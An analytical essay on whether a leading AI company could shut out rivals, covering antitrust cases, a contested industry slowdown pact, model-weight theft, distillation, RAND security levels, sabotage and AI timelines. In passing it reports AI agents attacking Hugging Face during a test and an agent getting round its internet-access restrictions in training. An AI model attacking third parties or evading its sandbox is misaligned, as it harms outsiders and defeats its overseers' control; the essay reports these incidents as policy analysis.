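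A company with monopoly power excludes rivals when it makes it harder for them to compete by means other than offering customers something better. In 2001 a federal appeals court found that Microsoft had done this to protect Windows, partly through contracts that kept computer makers and internet providers from promoting a rival browser. An AI leader might do something similar by paying cloud companies to refuse its rivals' models or by buying up scarce chips that it did not need. A dominant company could also face legal risk if it forbade customers to build competing models, though it might defend the rule as protection against copying.

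The plaintiff must first show that the company has monopoly power or, in a case of attempted monopolisation, a dangerous probability of getting it. In a 1945 ruling against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent of a market was enough, that 60 or 64 percent was doubtful and that 33 percent was certainly too little. Anthropic and OpenAI both have large revenues, but they face several other strong companies, so neither is likely to meet that test today. A leader that kept its best model for internal use might not meet it either, because it would have no sales of that model and perhaps only a modest share of sales overall. Section 2 is therefore poorly suited to a company whose power comes from what it uses internally.

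In one notable AI exclusion case, Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025 over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. Apple argued that its deal with OpenAI was not exclusive. That November, a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss the case and did not explain why, according to *OpenAI, Apple lose bid to toss Elon Musk xAI suit over competition* (Mekelburg, 2025). The ruling did not decide whether the deal was lawful.

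Monopoly cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its advertising technology in January 2023 and won in April 2025, when the court found that Google had illegally acquired and maintained monopoly power. The judge decided on remedies only in September 2026, and Google plans to appeal. An AI leader could do everything it needed to do to shut out its rivals in far less than those three and a half years. California's new law against monopolisation, which takes effect in 2027, gives authorities another basis for suing but will not necessarily make the courts faster.

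### Refusing to supply a competitor

OpenAI moved to stop supplying Cursor after a competitor, SpaceX, bought it. American law generally lets a business choose its customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The larger company also refused to sell its rival lift tickets at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the larger company because it had ended a profitable arrangement and turned away sales, apparently to hurt a smaller competitor.

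Cursor could point out that OpenAI, too, was ending a voluntary arrangement and giving up revenue. But OpenAI does not appear to have a monopoly, and Cursor can use models from Anthropic, Google and others. OpenAI could also argue that it had a legitimate reason to keep its models away from a competitor's subsidiary, such as preventing distillation. Cursor would probably lose, but it would have a stronger case against a company that was alone at the frontier and still sold the same model to everyone else.

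A leader that never sold its best model would be even safer under competition law. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court described *Aspen Skiing* as close to the outer limit of the law and noted that Verizon had not been selling the disputed services to the public. Given that reasoning, Cotra's proposed duty to sell internal models would almost certainly need a new law.

### Agreeing to slow down

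Competitors can also limit one another's progress by agreement, which costs far less than a merger. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Holland & Knight, a law firm, describes three steps in the proposal. First, each AI company would let independent evaluators work inside it, which it could do alone. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and perhaps on limits to computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, other governments would join. The second step creates most of the legal risk.

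Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei the same day. Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1, and want an injunction and triple damages for subscribers across the country. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint contains no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The subscribers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance. They also cite his remark that some safety talks would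 need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They accept that AI may be dangerous and do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

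The plaintiffs first have to prove that there was an agreement. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", does not commit SpaceXAI to anything. *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware) says the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to a July statement about competitive pressure. If that is the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, it is weak evidence of a deal between the companies, because individual employees signed it. OpenAI's pauses in training are not illegal if it decided on them alone.

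The plaintiffs must also show that the agreement harmed them, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both released better flagship models in November. In a separate case described by Legal 500, Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. Subscribers to AI services could face the same difficulty. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the AI case was still going in mid-November, when the judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the other defendants.

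If there was an agreement, much would depend on how the court classified it. Courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal in itself, whatever its motive. They judge most other collaborations by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight considers the classification decisive, and contrasts a promise to slow down together with a joint investment in safety research that lets each company set its own timetable. Vinson & Elkins, another law firm, similarly thinks joint safety tests are lawful but doubts that the rule of reason would protect a pact to slow innovation (Legal 500, *Demandados por querer ir más despacio*, 2026).

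Good intentions may not be a defence under competition law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the defence that competition itself was unreasonable, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Amodei's case for pacing is close to the engineers' argument, though the danger he describes is much greater.

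### Would the government grant an exemption?

Amodei asked for government mediation or a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and Lehane did not expect to need one. But by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

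Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that a request for regulation together with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. He thought the companies wanted barriers that would protect them from new competitors. The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, the head of its Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with concerns. None had asked for a meeting by 17 September, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Woodward was considering an update to 2014 guidance that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

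Such guidance could cover dangerous flaws in models, attacks and defenses against them. It would be much less useful for an agreement on when to train or release a model, because that is close to an agreement on output. It also wouldn't bind judges or stop private lawsuits. The companies could get more certainty about a specific plan by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue.

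Congress could give stronger protection. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would let AI companies cooperate on some security threats (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). But most of the competition experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and several preferred guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The voluntary accord that the main companies signed at the White House in September gave them no immunity.

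The safety argument for an exemption is that a company cannot slow down alone without giving up its position. Amodei thinks AI is now speeding up its own development too fast for safety research to keep up. He also cites the July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If he is right, each company may rationally take risks that all of them would prefer to avoid, and a law against coordinating makes this worse.

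Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by another name" that would let the largest companies write the rules for everyone. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Even if their fears were sincere, the companies would benefit from spending less on a race while charging the same for subscriptions.

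A slowdown alone would not protect the companies from outsiders. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival and eight months ahead of an open-weight developer. If the leader and its rival both stop for six months, they stay three months apart, but the outsider comes within two months of the leader. To keep outsiders away, the companies would also need rules that newcomers could not afford to follow or a government willing to restrict them. That is why Ferguson objects to combining regulation with an exemption.

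Such a pact also would not leave one company alone at the frontier. If it limited the use of AI to improve AI, it would prevent the leader from turning a lead of a few months into a huge capability gap, and the followers that signed would gain the most. The pact could still harm customers by protecting a small group of companies from competition.

### Could a court undo a merger?

If the authorities failed to stop a merger in time, they could still challenge it later. Between 1917 and 1919 the chemical company DuPont bought about 23 percent of General Motors. The government sued in 1949, and the Supreme Court ruled against DuPont in 1957 and later made it give up the shares. The case shows that section 7 also covers the kind of minority stake that Lindqvist thought could prepare the way for a takeover. But a full merger would be harder to undo, because a block of shares is easy to separate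 from the company that owns it.

Organisations are harder to split once they have combined. A hospital group near Chicago bought a competitor in 2000, and the FTC ruled in 2007 that the purchase was illegal. By then the hospitals had been working as one for seven years, so the FTC let them stay together and ordered them to negotiate prices with insurers separately. In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It lost in November 2025, more than 13 years after the Instagram deal, when the judge found that the FTC had not proved the company, by then called Meta, still had a monopoly.

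Judges have been reluctant to break up technology companies even after finding a violation. In the advertising case, the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its ad exchange. The judge instead ordered Google to make its tools work with competitors' tools and to let publishers take their data elsewhere, under six years of supervision.

An AI merger would be easier to undo in one respect, because model weights can be copied. A court could order the merged company to give a complete set to a new competitor, and the merged company would still have its own. The court could also order it to transfer data centres and chip contracts. But researchers from both sides would have learned each other's algorithmic secrets, which a court could not reverse. Many researchers might also refuse to join the new company, and the court could not force them to.

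The models would also become outdated during the litigation. The judge in the Google case took more than 16 months to choose a remedy after finding a violation. At the usual rate, the best AI models gain about 19 points on the Epoch index in that time, so a competitor created with models from the date of the first ruling would start far behind. To restore competition, the court would have to order the merged company to give the competitor its latest models, along with enough staff and computing power to build the next ones.

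## How to judge whether the lead would survive theft and sabotage

A thief could give a competitor the leader's latest model weights, just as a court could order the leader to give them to a new competitor when breaking up an AI merger. A saboteur could delay the leader until its rivals caught up. How much of the lead would survive depends on how often such attacks succeed and how much time the leader loses to each one.

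### What a follower could take

Stealing the weights is the quickest way to get a working model. RAND (2024) points out that the thief then needs only chips and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. The thief avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and also escapes the developer's restrictions. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, says in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that his research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. A thief could therefore use abilities that the leader withholds from most of its customers, such as advanced hacking.

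A stolen model gets no better unless the thief can improve it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), says algorithmic secrets are more useful than a stolen model for making improvements. The report's example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a technique that made chatbots much more useful. A company that stole the technique before its inventors published it could have improved every model it trained afterwards.

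Secrets also save computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. A follower eight months behind in algorithms therefore needs about twice as much computation to match the leader's model, and stealing the secrets would remove that handicap. But if the follower had only a tenth of the leader's chips, the secrets would have to be worth far more to make up for the shortage:

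8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months of progress

No company is 27 months ahead today, but if automated research made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the leader could make 27 months of progress in under three months. A thief with few chips would then have much more to gain from stealing the leader's secrets.

In distillation, a follower trains its model on examples of how the leader's model answers questions or completes tasks. The follower still needs a model of its own to train, and it can copy only what customers can see the leader's model do. A leader that kept its best model to itself would be safe from distillation, but someone could still steal the model.

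Departing employees know which ideas worked and which failed, so a new employer can avoid repeating expensive experiments. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to explain in a conversation. But an employee cannot memorise terabytes of model weights, and the data centres stay with the old employer.

| What the follower gets | What it can do at once | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
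| Model weights | Run the model without the leader's restrictions | Chips to run many copies, and the means to build the next model |
| Algorithmic secrets | Train better models with the same chips | A finished model, data and enough chips to train one |
| Outputs for distillation | Teach its own model some of the leader's abilities | The original model and anything the leader does not sell |
| Former employees | Copy successful ideas and skip failed ones | The weights, most of the code and the chips |

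### How often a thief would have to succeed

Suppose a follower steals the leader's best model every six months and needs one month to put it to use. Each stolen model is one month old when the follower starts using it and seven months old when the next one replaces it. If k is the number of months between thefts and u is the number needed to put a stolen model to use, then

greatest lag = k + u

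The average lag is u + k/2, or four months in this example. Theft caps the leader's head start at k + u months, but the follower's own research may already keep the gap smaller. Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average until the end of 2025. The table shows what a follower that far behind would gain from theft if it needed a month to use each stolen model.

| Time between thefts | Age of the stolen model in use | Follower's greatest lag |
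|---|---|---|
| No thefts | – | 7 months |
| 12 months | 1 to 13 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 1 to 7 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 1 to 4 months | 4 months |
| 1 month | 1 to 2 months | 2 months |

Anthropic was only 1.7 months behind OpenAI in September 2026, so even stealing OpenAI's weights every month would have helped it very little. Companies and states further behind have the most to gain from stealing weights, and a leader that had outpaced or bought its close rivals would have to worry mainly about these more distant ones.

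The interval between successful thefts, k, depends on how often thieves try and how likely each attempt is to succeed. If a state makes ten serious attempts a year and each has a 20 percent chance, it will steal a model about twice a year, so k is about six months. To lengthen k to two years, the leader would have to cut the chance of success to 5 percent.

A single theft could be enough if the thief took a model that could automate AI research. The thief would then have its own AI researchers, though fewer of them if it had fewer chips. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumption about how much extra researchers help, a tenth as many would make progress about half as fast. Suppose the leader is moving at ten times the old pace and the thief, after a month's preparation, moves at five times. Seven months after the theft, the thief would be four months behind the leader, a gap equal to 40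 months of progress at the old pace. The thief would probably be even further behind, because having fewer chips would also slow its experiments. To stay closer, it would need more chips or another theft.

### What thieves have taken so far

In the clearest proven case, the thief was a Google software engineer, Linwei Ding. According to the indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and eventually took more than 500. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. While still at Google, he worked with one Chinese start-up and founded another. Google first questioned him in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first upload. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

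Ding did not take a frontier model's weights or the chips needed to train one, and neither start-up became a leading AI developer. But a year and a half is many times longer than OpenAI's lead in September 2026, so a follower able to use what it stole could have caught up before the leader discovered the theft. A conviction years later would not have undone the damage. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on AI security, notes in her talk *Security* (2025) that Ding's theft happened at a company many people regard as a leader in security.

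Distillation is faster. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax could therefore start collecting the new model's outputs almost immediately, though it still had to train on them. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot check, and it does not show how much the three companies' models improved as a result.

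In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release (*Closing the AI Security Gap*, 2026). Using a model this way is much less serious than copying its weights, because the company can cut off access once it notices.

Nobody has publicly proved that a state has stolen the weights of a leading American model, but the lack of proof is weak evidence that none has. Ladish argues victims never detect most state attacks, and he expects thieves have already taken weights or other important secrets. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said security staff at AI companies had told him "we're probably penetrated by the CCP already" (the Chinese Communist Party). His sources are anonymous and were giving their opinion, but they work on the companies' defences.

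### The five security levels

RAND's scale classifies security by the attackers it is meant to stop. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, says RAND assumes that the weakest attackers, amateurs, can spend up to $1,000 and several days, and that the next weakest, professional hackers, can spend up to $10,000 and several weeks.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it requires |
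|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern software, good passwords and a basic ability to respond to attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, and good security practice throughout the company |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Few people with access to weights, and two independent layers of protection |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Critical protections built into hardware, and four independent layers |
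| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for those in production use, and eight independent layers |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 matters most for a leader. SL4 is meant to stop operations that a top state could carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 is meant to stop the handful that such a state cares about most. Stealing the models of a company about to gain a decisive strategic advantage would surely be among that handful.

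RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about what it takes to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" stop most such operations. A leading company that reached SL5 would still have to assume that some thefts might succeed.

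The lower security levels are useful even if they can't stop a company's most capable enemies, because they reduce how many thieves can succeed. A state that stole a leading model would have good reason to keep it from everyone else. If it did, the leader would face one more rival, whereas a model that criminals could steal might soon reach dozens.

### Where companies stand, and how long SL5 would take

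Companies do not publish their security levels, so these estimates come from outsiders. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps doing some of the work for SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies broadly at SL3 in 2026. If these guesses are right, the companies improved by about one level in two years, and the remaining two levels are much harder to reach.

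RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. Ladish said in his talk that an earlier RAND report had suggested the research might take as long as five years, though he did not know whether that was right and hoped it was wrong. Five years from his talk would be early 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that companies must start now on the parts that take longest if they want the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

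Thiergart's task force wants American companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. That would be a great improvement. But even three months is longer than OpenAI's September lead, so a company would have to begin the switch before it had the model it most wanted to protect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* expects that, without a change of course, AI research will be automated before anyone reaches SL5.

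Competition makes companies reluctant to spend enough on security. Ladish guesses that SL5 might cost about a third of an AI company's budget, though he admits he has little basis for the figure. A company that spent that much while its rivals did not would fall behind. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND researcher Sella Nevo adds that some harms, such as a weakness that a foreign state secretly plants to exploit in wartime, would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime. Nevo also found that the companies' public commitments fell far short of SL5. Google DeepMind, for example, planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

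A leader that expected to dominate the world would have a much stronger reason to pay for security. But it would have to start years earlier, when it was only one of several companies that might become the leader.

### How strict security slows research

Protecting secrets disrupts research more than protecting weights does, because a company can lock weights in a few secure servers, but its researchers need the secrets to do their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate five-level scale for secrets. Its main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that each person knows only part of it. At the fourth level, researchers could not use AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems, and the company would restrict their foreign travel. At the fifth, they could not work on sensitive ideas from home or move between the most secret projects,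 and they might have to live on site.

Such rules would make it harder to combine ideas from different teams, which is often how AI research advances. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation used in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also doubts that the companies could replace the many foreign citizens on their technical staff or wait for ordinary security clearances. She leaves open whether a company could keep running its models for users at SL5.

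The leader can estimate how long it could afford these restrictions. If its rivals keep their usual pace, then

months until the lead disappears = lead ÷ fraction of progress lost

If strict security made the leader's research 20 percent slower, a 1.7-month lead would disappear in 8.5 months and a three-month lead would disappear in 15 months. If it made research a third slower, the 1.7-month lead would last about five months. The leader's best option is therefore to impose the strictest rules only for a short time, when its models are most worth stealing. It also loses less of its lead if its rivals have to follow the same rules.

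The weights are easier to protect if the leader keeps its model for internal use, because it can then isolate the model. A model on sale has to stay connected to millions of customers. Even for internal use, RAND's experts disagreed about how many people could safely have access. Some said only a few dozen, while others thought that was impractical or unnecessary. But a leader that used its best model to automate research would want most of its researchers, and many thousands of AI agents, to work with it. Thiergart argues that companies should treat the AI systems themselves as possible insider threats.

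### A saboteur only has to cause delay

A thief has to get a working model out of the company and then find the chips to run it. A saboteur only has to slow the leader down, because any delay helps every rival that is still working. Suspected tampering could be enough, since the leader might have to stop and check the model before using it for anything important.

Thiergart thinks the danger is greatest when AI begins to automate research and progress accelerates. Nobody knows how long a company would take to recover from sabotage then, and she thinks it might never regain its position. The company would still lose only as much calendar time as the interruption lasted, as it would in a voluntary pause. But if a rival overtook it, then kept its own models secret and used them to accelerate, the company would have to catch up with a much faster competitor.

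OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 show roughly how long a serious disruption can delay a company. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) on hold until 28 August. The median model has stayed at the top for seven weeks, and OpenAI's own lead in September was a little over seven weeks, so two weeks is more than a quarter of either.

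In September an agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and stayed at or near the top of the rankings. Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. A leader's advantage over its closest rival shrinks by the difference between their delays, so Anthropic's pauses would have offset some of OpenAI's lost time.

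These pauses followed accidents, and OpenAI chose when to stop and restart. A saboteur would try to interrupt work at the worst moment and could do it more than once. Four two-week interruptions in a year would delay the leader by eight weeks, enough to erase OpenAI's September lead if its rivals kept working.

The leader can limit the damage from sabotage by keeping copies of its weights and code in several places, but each copy gives thieves another target. Spare computing capacity doesn't add a target as long as it holds no weights until the leader needs it. But it is expensive, because the leader would have to leave scarce chips idle or interrupt other work to free them.

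In March 2026, Amazon reported that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. It advised customers to move their work to other regions. These sites provided general cloud computing, and there is no public evidence that the damage delayed a frontier model. A large training run would be harder to move than an ordinary business application, because few sites have enough chips. But most of the leading American companies' computing is in the United States, where a foreign attack would be harder to carry out and far more dangerous for the attacker.

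### Would states sabotage a bid for dominance?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, argue that powerful states would not let a rival use AI to dominate them. They reason that a state with a vastly superior AI could impose its will on everyone else if it kept control of the AI, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Other states would therefore have a strong reason to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeded.

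They also think sabotage would be fairly easy, because AI projects depend on people, software and large buildings that are hard to protect. Once every state understood this, none would expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none would try. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

The argument is about states, but a foreign government might see little difference between a project run by the American government and one run by an American company that the government could take over. It would have less reason to attack a company that merely sold the best chatbot. A company could therefore be alone at the frontier for some time without provoking sabotage, as long as other states did not expect it to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

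The deterrent works only if states can tell when a project has become dangerous. That would be harder than spotting a missile launch, because much of the progress in a software intelligence explosion would happen on chips that a company already owned. If the leader kept its models to itself, outsiders might see little change. A state with three months to act could spend most of that time collecting evidence and deciding what to do. It could also mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and attack without good reason.

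Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to provide much of the evidence. They also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check what a data centre was doing without revealing its secrets. The threat of sabotage might persuade states to accept inspections, but they would have to negotiate them before progress became very fast. Until inspections were agreed, states would have to rely mostly on spies. That could plausibly work if Kokotajlo's sources are right about how far China has already penetrated the companies.

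Escalation is a harder problem. An attack on American data centres could lead the United States to retaliate, possibly against a country with nuclear weapons. A state might therefore hesitate until it was too late, and the leader might gamble that it would. The state would also have to act first, on uncertain evidence, against a project that had not yet harmed anyone, whereas in nuclear deterrence each side threatens to respond after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would respond at each stage, starting with the least violent measures, and to build data centres far from cities. This might reduce misunderstandings and casualties but would not remove the danger of war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a state would consider a rival's overwhelming superiority even more dangerous.

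The leader could also try to make its computing power harder to disable by building a large data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still interfere with the data centre, and rivals would have years to act before it opened.

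Spreading the work among many ordinary data centres looks more practical. The leader would lose less if one of them failed, and an attacker would have to take more risks to stop the whole project. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a state could attack many sites or threaten something else its rival valued. Either would be a much larger act of aggression, so the threat would be less believable. But damaging a few sites might be enough. A leader seven weeks ahead could lose its position if the damage slowed its work for several months.

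These objections make it doubtful that sabotage would reliably stop a company, but the leading company could not assume that nobody would try it. A state might take the risk because it had only a few months to act.

### What a company can buy, and what only a state has

A company with enough money and time can probably reach SL3 on its own, and the leading companies may already have done so. It can limit access, watch for insider threats, hire experts to test its defences and pay for spare computing capacity. It can also look for customers who are distilling its models. It may be able to do much of the work for SL4, but RAND thinks SL5 will probably require help from the national security community.

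| Threat | What a company can buy | What needs a state |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | Better software, isolated servers, expert testing | Intelligence about foreign attackers and their plans |
| Theft by staff | Monitoring, background checks, smaller teams | Government vetting, counterintelligence and prosecution |
| Distillation | Detection, limits on use, keeping models private | Sanctions against foreign companies |
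| Use of stolen models | Faster progress, so that they soon become obsolete | Controls on exports of chips |
| Covert sabotage | Backups, careful checks, spare capacity | A credible threat of punishment |
| Physical attack | Guards, several sites | Military defence and the power to retaliate |

Government counterintelligence is especially hard for a company to replace. A company can investigate strange behaviour on its own network, but a government may learn of an operation by spying on the people planning it. A government can also question suspects and share secret warnings with several companies. If foreign agents have already joined the company, its managers may be unable to tell them from loyal employees.

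A company can make sabotage harder, but it has no lawful way to retaliate against a foreign state. Only a government can threaten another government with serious punishment. Governments can also negotiate limits on sabotage and agree on inspections. These powers would matter even at SL5, because that level is not meant to protect a data centre from military attack.

A government can make a stolen model less valuable by controlling chip exports. A follower that stole the best model but could not buy enough chips would run fewer copies and improve them more slowly. Export controls work less well against a state that already has large data centres or can make good chips itself.

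Government protection does not guarantee safety either. Ladish notes that China went through less secure contractors to steal plans for the F-35 fighter, which had cost more than $50 billion to design. He also describes how Chinese hackers took 22 million records from the US government's personnel agency, including information from security clearance applications. AI companies depend on many suppliers too, so government help would have to protect those suppliers as well.

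Such help would also take time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that building the most secure facilities and getting government approval for them could take years. A company that asked for help only once it had a clear lead would probably lose that lead before the facilities were ready.

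## How timelines change the answer

How much a company could prepare before it has a clear lead depends on when AI reaches a given level, such as automating AI research. Forecasts of that date are called timelines. Takeoff speed, which is how fast capabilities rise after that point, is a separate question, so someone can expect AI to reach that level late and still expect a fast takeoff.

### Why the date and the speed both matter

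A three-month lead becomes a 30-month capability gap with a tenfold speed-up, but only a six-month gap with a twofold one, whether the speed-up happens in 2028 or 2045. By 2045, however, the leader would have had far longer to buy rivals and improve its security, and governments far longer to prepare.

| Could one company shut out its rivals? | Slow takeoff (about twice the old pace) | Fast takeoff (ten times the old pace or more) |
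|---|---|---|
| AI automates research early, around 2028 | Unlikely. Several companies stay close together, and governments have time to react. | Possible for some months. The leader pulls away, but it has bought nobody and a determined state can probably steal its models. |
| AI automates research late, around 2045 | Unlikely. One company may dominate sales, but new rivals and regulators have had time to respond. | Possible, and perhaps lasting, for a company that is still ahead, has already dealt with its rivals and has stayed out of state control. |

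Davidson and Houlden's simulations for Forethought suggest a speed between those in the two columns. The researchers do not expect progress averaged over a year to reach 30 times the old pace without a radically new approach to AI.

The date of takeoff may also affect its speed. Discoveries would presumably be harder to make by 2045 than in 2028, which would tend to slow takeoff, but companies would also have far more chips to run AI researchers on, which would tend to speed it up.

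### When forecasters expect it

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. One is the Automated Coder, which exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates for this milestone of mid-2028 from Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from his colleague Eli Lifland, meaning that each thought it was as likely to come before his date as after it. By August, the group had moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

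One of the group's methods is simple enough to reproduce. If AI makes engineers u times as productive, the group assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a u of 20. The time remaining was therefore

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That points to spring 2028, but the date depends heavily on the starting figure. In October, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Putting 12 into the formula instead of 2 leaves about four months. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort in informal polls.

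METR had better evidence from inside Anthropic. It spent 11 weeks examining the company's training data, computing records and test results, and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

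This led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which they define roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

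Lifland and colleagues' methods produce dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers also published in a hurry and accept that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

METR's estimate has weaknesses too. It rests largely on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot judge the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

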